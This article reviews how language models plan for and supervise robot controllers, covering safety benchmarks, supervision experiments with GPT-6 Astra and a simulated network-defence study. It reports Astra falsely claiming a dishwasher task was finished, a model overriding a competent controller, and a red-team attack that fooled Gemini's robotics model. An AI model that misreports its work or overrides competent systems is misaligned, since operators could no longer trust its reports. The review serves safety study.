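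ASIMOV-2.0, released with Gemini Robotics 1.5, has three parts. The first uses short scenarios based on real injury reports. In one, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model must predict the likely injury, its severity and whether alerting the grandmother would reduce the risk. In the second part, the model receives the robot's physical limits, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kilograms, and must point to the objects in a picture that the robot may lift. In the third, the model must identify the last moment in an AI-generated video of an accident when someone could have prevented the injury. ER 1.5 did better than its predecessor at recognising risks and judging when to intervene.

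A model could do well on all of this and still direct a robot badly, because it might describe a danger correctly without refusing to act. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google introduced with Gemini Robotics 2, tests the model while it is directing a VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says that the test measures whether the orchestrator refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. SayCan's second number gave a similar estimate of whether a task was possible, but the orchestrator now has to make that estimate itself.

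Google's launch posts don't give ASIMOV-Agentic scores, but they chart results from two related tests. In Utomo's transcription, ER 2 followed safety instructions 97.9% of the time, compared with 47.2% for ER 1.6, 95.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 91.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On detecting people within a metre of the robot, ER 2 scored 93%, compared with 51.1% for ER 1.6, 77.1% for Opus 5 and 83.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ER 1.6 was only a few months old and Google had trained it specifically for robots, yet both general-purpose models beat it by a wide margin, so training a model to understand physical space evidently did not make it safe.

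According to Hansen and Xu, ER 2 stops a humanoid when someone comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. But a score of 93% is low for a safety stop, and speed may be a bigger problem. Utomo notes that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts only one camera frame a second. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second could cross the one-metre margin between two frames.

Google does not present this stop as sufficient. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers the 1.5 models, calls the same feature part of ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company describes its safeguards as layers that should cover each other's gaps, and the lower layers include conventional collision avoidance. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare, transport and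 anything else where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone or damage property. Read strictly, this prohibition could rule out much of what a strong humanoid might do around people.

Letting the orchestrator veto its own instructions is also a structural weakness. If it mistakes a glass door for an open doorway, it will probably send the robot through and approve the move. A separate gate with its own sensors or rules might not make the same mistake.

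### Sentences or internal signals

Figure's Helix 02 also puts a language model above a faster learned policy, but the two communicate through a vector that people can't read. Nvidia's GR00T N1 is broadly similar. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the VLAs in which a separate decoder generates continuous movements from visual and language features. These features are numbers that a network computes while processing the camera images and the instruction. GR00T doesn't necessarily produce a sentence describing the next step.

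Helix 02 extends learning to the lowest layer. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reports that System 0, its balance network, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code. The network has 10 million parameters, and Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human movement data, using over 200,000 simulated environments in parallel. With it, the robot can close a drawer with its hip and lift a dishwasher door with its foot when its hands are full. Engineers can no longer inspect this layer line by line and must rely mostly on testing it. That loss may be smaller than it sounds, since the deadlock that halted Remote Agent was in hand-written code.

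Passing instructions between the layers as sentences has practical advantages. A filter or a person can read "put the knife in the drawer" and block it before the arm moves, and a log of instructions helps show afterwards whether the plan or the movement was at fault. The failure table for ER 1.5 depends on that distinction. Because the interface is ordinary language, ER 2 can also direct different VLAs, and Google could put a human operator in the VLA's place, which would not be possible with Helix's vector.

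An instruction in words carries less detail than a vector can. Ten words chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry at most about 130 bits of information, while a vector of 500 16-bit numbers can carry up to 8,000. "Pick up the rain jacket" leaves out where to hold it, how firmly, and what to do about the sleeve caught on a hanger. The VLA has to work these out from its own cameras, even if the orchestrator has already detected the caught sleeve. Engineers can also train two networks joined by a vector as one system, so that the upper one learns to send whatever the lower one needs. This is harder with sentences, because training normally adjusts a network by small amounts, and a choice between words can't be adjusted that way.

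Some designs use messages that carry more detail than a sentence but can still be inspected by people. ER 1.5 can mark a point on a camera image, such as the rim of a bowl, and draw a path that avoids obstacles. Qin and colleagues also describe CoT-VLA, which first generates a picture of how the scene should look and then moves the robot to match it. A person could see from the picture, for example, that the robot was about to put a mug on the edge of a table.

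The Gemini VLA's written thoughts make part of the lower layer readable as well. The VLA made considerably more progress on multi-step tasks with these thoughts switched on, probably because turning a request into short steps and turning short steps into motion are each easier than doing both at once. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* also says that people can use the thoughts to predict what the robot will do next. It supports this with examples but does not measure how often the movement matches the thought. The VLA writes each thought before it moves and uses it as an input when generating the movement, but nothing forces the movement to follow the thought.

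A readable instruction can also be wrong in a way that its wording doesn't reveal. In one of Google's automated attacks on its own models, an attacking model asked ER 1.5 to point to a bag of sea salt and vinegar crisps in a scene that contained none, and ER 1.5 pointed to the jalapeño crisps. Any filter that checks only text would pass "Pick up the sea salt and vinegar crisps", or an instruction to fetch medicine from a cabinet where the orchestrator has misread a label. Catching such errors would require comparing the instruction with the scene.

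How much a person can oversee also depends on how long each instruction takes to carry out. An instruction to put a knife in a drawer doesn't specify the path of the blade, which the VLA chooses over the next several seconds. *LEASH* (2026), a study of safety checks for robots, concludes that long VLA skills speed up a robot but are harder to supervise. Shorter instructions would give a safety check more chances to intervene. The shortest would come from a language model that commands the arm directly, without a VLA, if it could run fast enough.

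## Claude and GPT-6 Astra on robots: how far down a language model can govern

A language model can control a robot arm without a VLA by looking at the camera images and writing the arm's next movement as a row of numbers. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study for Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested this and several less demanding arrangements with twelve models, half of them versions of Claude. In July 2026, these models could tell a robot where to go but mostly failed when they had to produce the movement themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can place a robot's hand with some skill. It still does badly at controlling individual joints, and at controlling any robot that falls over while waiting for the model's next command.

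### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

The tasks ranged from toy problems, such as balancing a pendulum, to controlling a fixed arm with seven joints, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a humanoid Unitree G1 with 29 joints. All the robots were simulated except one real Go2. The researchers invented one of the toy problems, TwinFlipper, in which the model works a pair of pinball flippers to keep a ball in the air. Problems like the pendulum appear often in the text that models learn from, so a good score on them might partly reflect memory.

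The models controlled these robots through four interfaces, each of which left them a different share of the decisions:

| Interface | What the language model settles | What it leaves to other software | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct commands | Each force or movement, step by step | Very little | 0 to 5.5% of arm tasks completed |
| Written code | A rule that turns sensor readings into commands | Running the rule | The Go2 balanced for nearly two seconds |
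| Training a policy | The reward, the network and the training schedule | The learning, and all control afterwards | GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best policies for making legged robots stand |
| Steering a pretrained policy | Speed and direction, or whether to accept a proposed movement | The joints | Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on navigation |

Most combinations of model and task got 35 trials, which is enough to show large differences but not small ones. A model with a true success rate of 50% could easily score between 33% and 67%. The arm tests had 200 trials per model (40 tasks, each from five starting positions), and the navigation tests had 100.

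For direct commands and written code, Berman and colleagues stopped the simulator's clock while the model computed its next output. Otherwise, the models would have failed just by being late. Real-time control of the legged robots would need about 83 commands a second, and models that answered without extended reasoning managed 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. At a high reasoning setting, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 usually took 15 to 60 seconds a turn. The stopped-clock results are therefore an upper limit, showing what the models could do if thinking took no time. In the arm tests, the arm was bolted to a table and couldn't fall over while waiting, so the researchers let the simulator keep running.

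### Joints, code and steering

Even with the clock stopped, direct control mostly failed. Opus 4.6 could keep the Go2 balanced but couldn't get it to stand up, and no model ever got the humanoid to its feet. The arm's tasks were simple kitchen jobs, such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model, Mythos Preview, completed 11 of 200 (5.5%), and several models completed none. Newer models reached, touched and grasped the right object more often than older ones, so there was some progress that the low success rates don't show.

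The arm test was also easier than controlling motors, because the model specified how the hand should move and other software calculated the joint angles. Most failures came from misjudging where things were.

Writing code avoids the speed problem, because the model writes the program beforehand and the program then runs as fast as the robot needs. It also suits supporting work, such as connecting to the robot and reading its sensors. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Opus 4.7 did both on a real Go2 and wrote software to drive it. The model took under 10 minutes on four tasks that had taken the fastest human team 181 minutes. But it could not write a program to nudge a beach ball gently back to the start, a task that requires seeing where the ball has rolled and correcting the next push. The human teams' programs had also failed at this, though people could do it with a hand-held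 controller.

Steering worked better. The model sent a walking policy a forward speed, a sideways speed and a rate of turn, and the policy moved the legs. In simulation, models could walk the robot to a marked table or through a simple maze, but they did badly when they had to remember where they had been. On the real Go2, no model completed a loop of an office corridor. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and steered towards the door until someone stopped the robot. The walking policy had no basis for rejecting the command, because walking towards a door is a valid command.

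Small additions to the model's input made a surprisingly large difference. A numerical compass heading improved navigation for every model the researchers tried it on. For the arm, they added a cursor that the model could move over the camera image to find out what was at that point and how far away it was. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps, which provide much of the same information, hardly helped. The information that reaches the top layer can evidently limit a system as much as the commands that layer is allowed to send.

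More reasoning made little difference to most models, and it seemed to hurt performance on some tasks. The main exception was Mythos Preview, whose navigation score rose from 40 at the lowest reasoning setting to 54 at the highest.

### Supervising a VLA that is usually right

In the most informative test, Berman and colleagues put a VLA called MolmoAct between the language model and the arm. MolmoAct proposed each movement as seven numbers describing what the hand should do. The language model could pass the numbers on unchanged, edit them or replace them with its own, so it could veto any movement MolmoAct proposed.

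The 40 kitchen tasks come from LIBERO, a standard benchmark. *Understanding Robots* reports that MolmoAct scores 86% on it. Every language model did much better supervising MolmoAct than working without it, but still did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone, despite being more knowledgeable.

Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the highest success rate in direct control, but as a supervisor it lost more of MolmoAct's performance than Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 did. It overrode MolmoAct in cases where MolmoAct would have succeeded on its own. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 left more of MolmoAct's commands unchanged than any other model did. The researchers counted a command as followed only if all seven numbers were identical, so a tiny edit counted the same as a harmful one. The follow rate is therefore only a rough measure of how much harm the supervisor did.

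A high follow rate could also come from a model that accepts anything. To test this, the team built three new tasks in scenes from the same benchmark. MolmoAct failed at all three on its own. Each model had 36 attempts, so only large differences between models are meaningful.

Opus 4 and 4.1 followed MolmoAct about as often as before, although it was now wrong, so their earlier deference had not come from judging it to be right. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed it much less, which suggests that they could tell it was failing, though they often couldn't correct the movement. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did somewhat better than MolmoAct alone. Only Mythos Preview, which had interfered too much when the VLA was competent, completed a sizeable share of the tasks.

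### When a supervisor should defer

A little arithmetic shows why interference is so expensive. Suppose the supervisor either leaves the VLA alone for a whole task or takes over completely, and that it succeeds with probability *q* when it takes over. Let *d* be the share of the VLA's 14% of failures in which it takes over, and *f* the share of the VLA's 86% of successes in which it takes over by mistake. The change in the overall success rate is

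0.14 × *d* × *q* − 0.86 × *f* × (1 − *q*).

The first term represents the runs the supervisor rescues, and the second represents the runs it spoils. With *q* = 0.055, the best result in direct control, and a supervisor that spots every failure (*d* = 1), the supervisor does more good than harm only if *f* is below about 0.0095, meaning that it interferes with fewer than one in 100 of the runs that were going well. If it could complete half the tasks by itself, that limit would rise to about one in six. MolmoAct always failed on the new tasks, so there were no successful runs to spoil, and any takeover that sometimes worked was a gain.

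Real supervision is finer-grained than this. A model that edits one movement may put the hand back where the VLA can finish the job, so its chance of success after an intervention is probably well above 5.5%. But it still needs to know how likely the VLA is to succeed from here and how likely its own replacement is to succeed. It should override only if the second probability is higher, even when the VLA's movement looks wrong. SayCan's estimate of whether a skill would work supplied the first probability, but a supervisor that sees only a proposed movement has to guess both.

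The results are also evidence against always giving the more intelligent component the last word. Mythos Preview surely had more information than MolmoAct about kitchens, plates and stoves, but it lacked practice at moving an arm, and it overrode MolmoAct on how to move the arm. Berman and colleagues draw a different conclusion about safety, which is that testing a language model on its own will understate what it can do when connected to a competent controller.

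### What GPT-6 Astra changed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. The robotics evaluator Robocurve had a standard task in which a model places a block in a bowl by controlling a robot arm directly. Its co-founder Jay Chooi told Understanding Robots that the success rate rose from 5% with Anthropic's Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. But *LEASH* reports that Robocurve's results on fitting a puzzle piece were poor.

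Nvidia's researchers compared Astra with π0.5, a widely used VLA from Physical Intelligence, on the simulated benchmark RoboLab-120. *LEASH* summarises their report as finding that Astra succeeded much more often but took about 285 times as long per call. *Understanding Robots* gives 73 milliseconds for π0.5's predecessor, π0. If π0.5 is about as fast, Astra took roughly 20 seconds per call.

Other teams found smaller leads. In *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026), Astra succeeded in 53.2% of attempts without having seen a demonstration, against 46.0% for π0.5. The most detailed comparison is by Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, who ran 510 simulated episodes of 26 household, shop and factory tasks on a two-armed mobile robot. Astra succeeded in 46.7%. It had one annotated demonstration per task, while the eight trained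 policies in the comparison had learned from 6,600, and six of the eight did worse than Astra. (These are averages over tasks, as are the other success rates from EBench.)

Astra's success rate varied sharply by type of task. It succeeded on 73.2% of short tasks, more often than any of the trained policies, and was especially good at picking out the right object, such as a thin bookmark on a crowded desk. Its success rate fell to 27.3% on long tasks and 11.3% on tasks requiring high precision. When inserting a peg into a hole, it brought the peg to the right place every time but usually failed to get it in.

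Yao and colleagues attribute much of this to how rarely Astra gets new images. It sends a hand position for the robot to move to and sees the result only when the movement is over. The median command lasted 48 simulator steps, or 1.6 seconds of motion. π0.5 gets new images after 1 second, and InternW0-Δ, a stronger trained policy, gets them after a third of a second. If a bottle tips over halfway through Astra's movement, the arm keeps moving as commanded. In one episode the second of three bottles fell, and Astra used its remaining 92 commands picking it up and then dealing with the third.

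Astra also reported seven times that it had finished loading the dishwasher when the door was still open, although the last picture in its demonstration showed the door closed. Some of its movements would be dangerous on real hardware. In 31 of the 510 episodes, it turned a wrist by 90 degrees or more in under a second. *LEASH* recorded harmful or nearly harmful behaviour in 11% of its simulated runs when Astra ran without a safety layer.

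### The limit lies near the joints

Two studies show more exactly how low Astra can go. *Embo-Harness* (2026) had frontier models command an arm in several ways. When the model set the angle of each joint, it succeeded 20% of the time without any examples. When it wrote out a sequence of eight movements at once, it succeeded 40% of the time. It did substantially better when it chose points in space and left the joints to inverse kinematics, the standard way to calculate which joint angles will put the hand at a given point. Astra's skill seems to come from knowing where things are, which a hand position expresses, unlike a joint angle. The study concludes that the skill does not come mainly from having learned how robots move.

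*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robotics company Galbot, includes a test at a still lower level of control, in which Astra sets the joints of a robot hand to keep turning a cylinder between its fingers. Astra kept the cylinder close to its target angle for 0.5% of the time, while a small policy that Galbot had trained for that one task managed 77%. When the object was a box, Astra never dropped it but turned it far too slowly. Rotating an object requires some fingers to let go while others hold on, and Astra tended to keep its grip.

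Astra did worse at walking. Galbot asked it to write out a humanoid's whole-body motion, half a second at a time, for a trained controller to follow. Each reply had to contain 1,625 mutually consistent numbers. Astra made five attempts at one obstacle course, with notes from the earlier attempts, and never reached the end. On the last attempt, the robot stayed upright for 30 seconds and got 2.6 metres closer to its goal. Those 30 seconds took 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, so the simulator was paused for about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total.

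The humanoid became useful when Astra gave simpler commands to a controller that could already coordinate a body. It succeeded in 50 of 60 trials of picking things up, carrying them and passing them from hand to hand. This success depended on the layer below Astra, as Alfred's had depended on the layers below its planner in 1993.

### Letting Astra accept or correct

Galbot also repeated the supervision experiment with a stronger model. π0.5 proposed 50 steps of motion. Astra could run the first 1 to 15 of them, or throw them away and substitute a correction of 1 to 5 steps. Yao and colleagues used a looser arrangement in which Astra could hand control to a policy for up to 10 seconds and then take it back. The two teams' results with π0.5 can be set side by side:

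| Simulated test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, 50 runs (Galbot) | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, 50 runs (Galbot) | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboCasa, 75 runs (Galbot) | 23% | 33% | 39% |
| EBench, 510 runs (Yao and colleagues) | 41% | 47% | 53% |

In all four tests, the pair did better than π0.5 alone, whereas every model in Anthropic's study had made MolmoAct do worse. Astra is probably a better supervisor, but it also had an easier job, because π0.5 failed most of the time on these tests and left more room for improvement than for harm. On RoboDojo, Galbot chose six of the ten tasks from the group on which π0.5 had done worst, and the 16% comes from published results, not from a run alongside the others. The fair comparison would be to test Astra on top of a VLA that succeeds 86% of the time, which nobody seems to have done.

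RoboLab reversed the ranking of the other three. Its tasks were mostly simple picking and placing, which Astra could do almost perfectly and π0.5 had not trained on, so π0.5's proposals were mainly a distraction. On RoboDojo, where π0.5 had trained on the tasks and many of them needed two arms, Astra left 85.6% of the steps to it. RoboCasa showed the same pattern within one test. The pair beat Astra alone by 28% to 16% on combinations of skills that π0.5 had met in training, but Astra alone won by 56% to 36% on new combinations. Each group had only 25 runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain, and the difference between the pair and Astra alone over all 75 runs could easily be chance.

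Averages like these also hide cases where supervision turned a success into a failure. π0.5 set up a coffee mug correctly in three out of five runs on its own, and in none with Astra reviewing it. In Yao and colleagues' test, Astra with π0.5 completed 91 episodes that Astra alone had failed, but failed 59 that Astra alone had completed.

Some of the losses came from Astra deferring too much to π0.5, the opposite of Mythos Preview's mistake. Astra gave π0.5 about two-thirds of all steps, and more than half even on tasks that π0.5 almost never completes. On the peg task, Astra succeeded 20% of the time alone and 5% with π0.5. Both mistakes come from not knowing how good the other component is at the task.

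Other losses arose at handover, which neither component faces when it works alone. After the policy returned control, Astra often moved one arm and sent no command to the other, which was holding something. Without a command to keep gripping, that hand let objects slip. The policy received only the original instruction for the whole task, so Astra couldn't tell it to fetch the cup first. These faults lie in the interface, and better engineering could probably fix them without a better model. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) addresses the missing instructions by training a fast local policy to follow detailed directions from a frontier model.

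Handing over movement doesn't necessarily reduce how much the language model is used. On RoboDojo, the pair used 45% fewer tokens (the chunks of text and image that a model processes) than Astra alone. But on RoboCasa, Galbot logged 8,941 calls to Astra when π0.5 was available and 7,910 when it wasn't, because Astra still had to read and judge each proposal.

### HomeBody: skills without a VLA

If Astra can find objects and plan hand movements, a robot may not need a VLA between the planner and its motor skills. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) removes the VLA from a Unitree G1. Astra chooses from a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place on a map, picking up an object, putting it down and opening a drawer. Each skill takes a target, such as an object Astra has selected in the camera image, and returns the result. The skills can retry after small errors without consulting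 Astra.

The robot first explores the room and records what it sees. Astra uses the recordings to build a simulated copy of the room, which serves as a memory of things out of view. When someone says "I forgot my medicine", Astra finds the drawer in the stored images and sends the robot across the kitchen to open it and bring the medicine back. It did this in an unfamiliar kitchen with no extra training.

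HomeBody uses a fixed list of skills, as SayCan did, but it has a far better language model and its targets don't have to be listed in advance. It learns that a skill doesn't work by trying it, whereas SayCan estimated beforehand whether a skill would work. Huh and colleagues demonstrate two household jobs in one kitchen, which shows that the arrangement can work but not how often it does. Their video of the robot taking something out of a drawer is sped up by 4 to 14 times.

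A small test by a vendor points to what such a library needs. Toloka, which sells data for training AI, tried Astra on a real two-armed robot with 20 fixed scenes per test. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that when Astra chose preset motions from their text descriptions, it put an object in a container in only 25% of attempts. When Astra controlled the hand directly from the camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts on a harder version with several objects and containers. Conventional control software written by Astra succeeded in 30% on that version and failed mostly because it had no rule for awkward shapes such as clamps. The difference between 18 and six successes out of 20 is real, though the test covered only one company's robot and one set of objects. Each attempt under direct control cost about $5.

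### Robots as tools, and the case against

In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), MIT researcher Isola argues that results like these could change how AI spreads through robotics. Language models already use calculators, web browsers and whole computers as tools, and Isola proposes that they can use robots in the same way. Today, giving a robot intelligence means building a model for that kind of robot and installing it, which is slow and deliberate. A language model in a data centre needs only access to the robot's sensors and motors, so any machine with an internet connection could gain new abilities overnight from a software update.

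The argument holds even if the language model is worse than a specialised one. Isola accepts that it is still far less capable than dedicated systems, but says it changes how quickly ordinary robots get some intelligence. Control over access therefore becomes the main safeguard. If a change of permissions is enough to make a robot capable, its owner may never make an engineering decision that would prompt a safety review. Isola also notes that the connection could be open to hackers.

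Isola concedes that delay and reliability are unsolved problems. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is much too large to run on a robot. A robot would therefore still need its own small model for when the connection fails. But Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought it entirely possible that one large model would eventually handle both reasoning and movement.

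Newer work has weakened the objection about speed more than any other. Smooth movement depends on how long a model takes to make each decision, relative to how long the resulting motion lasts. If that ratio is below 1, the robot can carry out one decision while the model works on the next.

| System | Time to decide | Motion it produces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, a small VLA | 0.073 s | 1 s | 0.07 |
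| X-VLA, another VLA | 0.143 s | 1.71 s | 0.08 |
| A language model trained for manipulation | 1.69 s | 2.66 s | 0.64 |
| Astra writing a humanoid's motion | 39.86 s | 0.12 s | about 330 |

The third row comes from *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026). The model starts on its next reply while the robot is still carrying out the last one, and the unfinished steps become the start of the new reply so that the two join up. This cut the share of time the robot spent waiting from 35.0% to 6.9% without lowering the success rate. Each decision still uses an image at least 1.69 seconds old. That delay hardly matters when the robot is picking up a cup, but it would matter if a child ran into the room.

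A very large language model can still produce robot movements quickly. *ScaleVLA* (2026) attaches a trained action network to a language model with 552 billion parameters, compared with about 15 billion for the largest VLAs in wide use. It produces a stretch of movement in a median of 216 milliseconds because the language model passes its internal features straight to the action network without writing out any reasoning first. This suggests that much of Astra's delay probably comes from reasoning in words. Because *ScaleVLA* skips that step, it lacks the readable explanation that Astra attaches to its commands.

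ScaleVLA needed four of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips to reach that speed, so a model of this size would normally have to run off the robot. Even a faster model can lose its connection to the robot. An arm on a workbench can then hold still until the connection is restored, unless it is pouring something. A humanoid has to keep balancing, and if it is carrying a pan of hot water, it also has to decide where to put the pan down.

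## A simulated network defence: changing the planner and the executor separately

Language models did badly at the lower levels of a robot's control system partly because they have little practice at moving joints and are slow to answer. Neither problem arises in a simulated computer network, where even the lowest-level decision is a choice from a list, such as which machine to disconnect, and the simulation advances only after the defender has chosen. Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026) used such a network in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*. They replaced the planner with a language model, then the executor as well, and left the rest of the system unchanged.

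### Where to defend, and what to do there

The simulator, Cyberwheel, comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It models a company's network as hosts (computers and servers) grouped into subnets. An attacker starts on a random host and follows a fixed script. The attacker looks for other hosts, scans them for openings, moves to a new one, gains more privileges there and finally disrupts a server. The defender sees alerts from unreliable detectors, not the attacker's true position.

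Every five steps, the planner picks a subnet to defend. At every step, the executor places a decoy in that subnet, isolates a host from the network or does nothing. Neither layer can veto the other, though the executor can keep the planner's choice from taking effect by doing nothing.

Both layers use the same reward. The defender loses 1 point when the attacker searches for machines, 10 when it moves to a new host and 50 when it disrupts a server. The defender gains 15 points for luring the attacker into a decoy and 25 for protecting a critical machine. It immediately loses 11 points for isolating a healthy host, slightly more than for letting the attacker move, so disconnecting everything is a losing strategy.

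The researchers compared three arrangements:

- In the baseline, both layers learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to earn more reward. The researchers trained a new pair for each size of network.
- In the planner-only version, a language model picked the subnet and the trained executor picked the action.
- In the last version, the same language model did both jobs, with no training on the task.

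They tried four general-purpose models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B) and two cybersecurity models (Foundation-Sec-8B and Trendyol-Cybersecurity-70B). The number before the B in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each defender faced 20 episodes of 100 steps on networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts.

### The executor made the larger difference

The main measure is impact, the percentage of steps in which the attacker disrupted a server. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

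| Network | Both layers trained | Language model as planner only | Language model at both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hosts | 1.22% | 16.45% | 0.10% |
| 100 hosts | 5.10% | 3.20% | 0.05% |
| 1,010 hosts | 15.20% | 9.25% | 0.00% |

On the large network, replacing the planner cut impact by about 6 percentage points, and replacing the executor as well removed the remaining 9.25 points. The attacker also moved to new hosts less often, in 1.00% of steps compared with 17.95% for the baseline.

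On the small network, the language model made the defence much worse unless it controlled both layers. As planner only, it raised impact more than thirteenfold. The attacker disrupted servers in more steps than it moved to new hosts, so it must have disrupted them repeatedly after a single break-in. One lapse in the defence can therefore produce dozens of bad steps, and the 16.45% could come from as few as four of the 20 episodes.

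Not every language model could do both jobs. With Qwen3-32B, impact stayed at or below 0.60% on all three networks, but with Llama-3.2-3B it reached 14.10% on the large one. With Trendyol-Cybersecurity-70B, impact rose from 0.05% on the small network to 11.60% on the large one, where the much smaller Foundation-Sec-8B kept it to 0.85%. Neither size nor cybersecurity training was enough to predict which model would keep impact low on a larger network.

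### Three planners with the same score

On the large network, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B produced identical results as planners. With each, the attacker moved to a new host in 235 of the 2,000 steps, disrupted a server in 185 and failed or hit a decoy in 500. The three models probably picked the same subnets, because the attacker followed a script, the random seed was the same and the trained executor always took its top-rated action. But they could have picked different subnets without changing what the executor did.

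The planner still had some effect on what the executor did, because the other three models produced slightly different results. But impact stayed between 8.40% and 10.85% across all six planners, even though the largest model had more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. On the small network, impact ranged from 0.25% to 16.45%, so the choice of planner mattered a great deal.

The number of hosts may explain this. In a network of 15 hosts, picking the right subnet leaves the executor only a few machines to choose between, but in a network of 1,010 it leaves many, and a good choice of subnet is wasted if the executor can't find the right machine. Analysing the decisions would show whether this happened, but Doppalapudi and colleagues have not yet done so.

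### Gaps in the experiment

The researchers tested three of the four combinations of planner and executor, leaving out a trained planner over a language-model executor. If that combination also cut impact to nearly zero, the language model's planning would have contributed almost nothing. If impact stayed at 10%, the success would have depended on using a language model in both layers. The researchers propose testing this combination next.

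The trained executor may also have been a weak baseline. Its results got worse as the network grew, even though it was trained afresh for each size, and the study did not try to match training effort or computing power. The defender's observations include an estimate of how far the attack on each host has progressed, so a simple rule, such as isolating the host where the attack appears most advanced, would have been a useful comparison.

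The published results also omit the reward, which would reflect the harm done by disconnecting healthy machines. A defender can protect a server by cutting it off from everyone, including the people who need it. An executor that isolates one host per step could disconnect the whole small network in 15 steps. On the large network, it could isolate at most 100 of the 1,010 hosts in an episode, so Llama-3.3-70B must have chosen its targets fairly well.

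All the runs used one random seed. Even if the 20 episodes count as independent, seeing no disrupted server in any of them is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% per episode. Some of the baseline's figures, such as 1.22%, don't correspond to a whole number of steps out of 2,000, which suggests that the baseline's averages cover a different number of runs. Unlike a human intruder, the attacker never adapted to the defence. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and ran in compressed form on a single chip, so current models would probably do better as executors.

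The most important gap for real use is decision time, which Doppalapudi and colleagues do not report. Their network result shows that a language model can make good low-level decisions when it has enough time, since Cyberwheel waited for Llama to finish. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026), in *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*, reviewed designs for factory control, where a controller may have to respond within seconds of a breakdown. They reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where a language model belongs, judging trained agents generally better for frequent, structured decisions and language models more promising for slower supervision.

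### L2M2: a language-model planner that speeds up training

A language model can also help while the lower layer is still learning. *L2M2* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1-8B to direct a group of agents that were learning to move by reinforcement learning. The model received a written description of the agents' positions and nearby obstacles, and chose where each agent should go next. A checker rejected any reply that was in the wrong format or outside the list of permitted moves, and the model then generated another.

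On an open map where agents had to reach a shared goal, those trained with the language-model planner succeeded 94.79% of the time after 200,000 training steps. Agents trained without it needed a million steps to reach 95.63%, so the planner cut training by about four-fifths. When Geng and colleagues added the planner to agents that had already finished training, it didn't improve their performance on this easy task, and the success rate was 95.00%.

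A harder map had a barrier with a gap in it. With the language model, the agents succeeded in 8.75% of attempts after 200,000 steps, compared with 6.25% after 1.5 million steps without it. Both success rates are so low that the reduction in steps has little practical value on this map.

The planner made more difference over long distances. In the game StarCraft II, four tanks had to cross a large map with cliffs and dead ends. Agents trained under a simple program that picked at random between three marked routes won 83.13% of the time under that program and 98.75% under the language model. Without marked routes, agents trained with no planner never reached the goal. Agents trained on the marked version reached it in 68.13% of attempts under the language model, though this varied widely between training runs. With a trained network as the planner, the figure was 14.68%.

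Some of this success came from the prompt, which told the language model how far the agents would be from the goal after each possible move. On an open map, always choosing the move that ends closest to the goal would probably work well without a language model. It would work less well among cliffs, where the direct route can lead to a dead end.

In both the StarCraft experiment and the 15-host network, a language model took charge of an executor that had trained under a different planner, but only the network defence suffered. One possible reason is that the tanks had practised following randomly chosen routes, whereas the network executor had practised only with its own trained planner and may have met a narrower range of orders. If so, the damage came from unfamiliar instructions, unlike the damage Mythos Preview did by overriding a competent VLA. In that case, engineers who expect to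 replace a planner should train the executor on varied commands, including poor ones.

### Which layer limits performance

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, also found that execution was the main obstacle for web agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in a browser. They gave three small models 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it as the home store. To take planning out of the comparison, they supplied plans based on experts' notes and corrected by hand.

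Even with these plans, GPT-5-nano completed every step of the plan in only 38.5% of tasks and succeeded at 36.4% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%, though GPT-5-nano judged all three, so the scores may be biased in its favour. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page. When it went directly to a web address, the address didn't exist 32% of the time.

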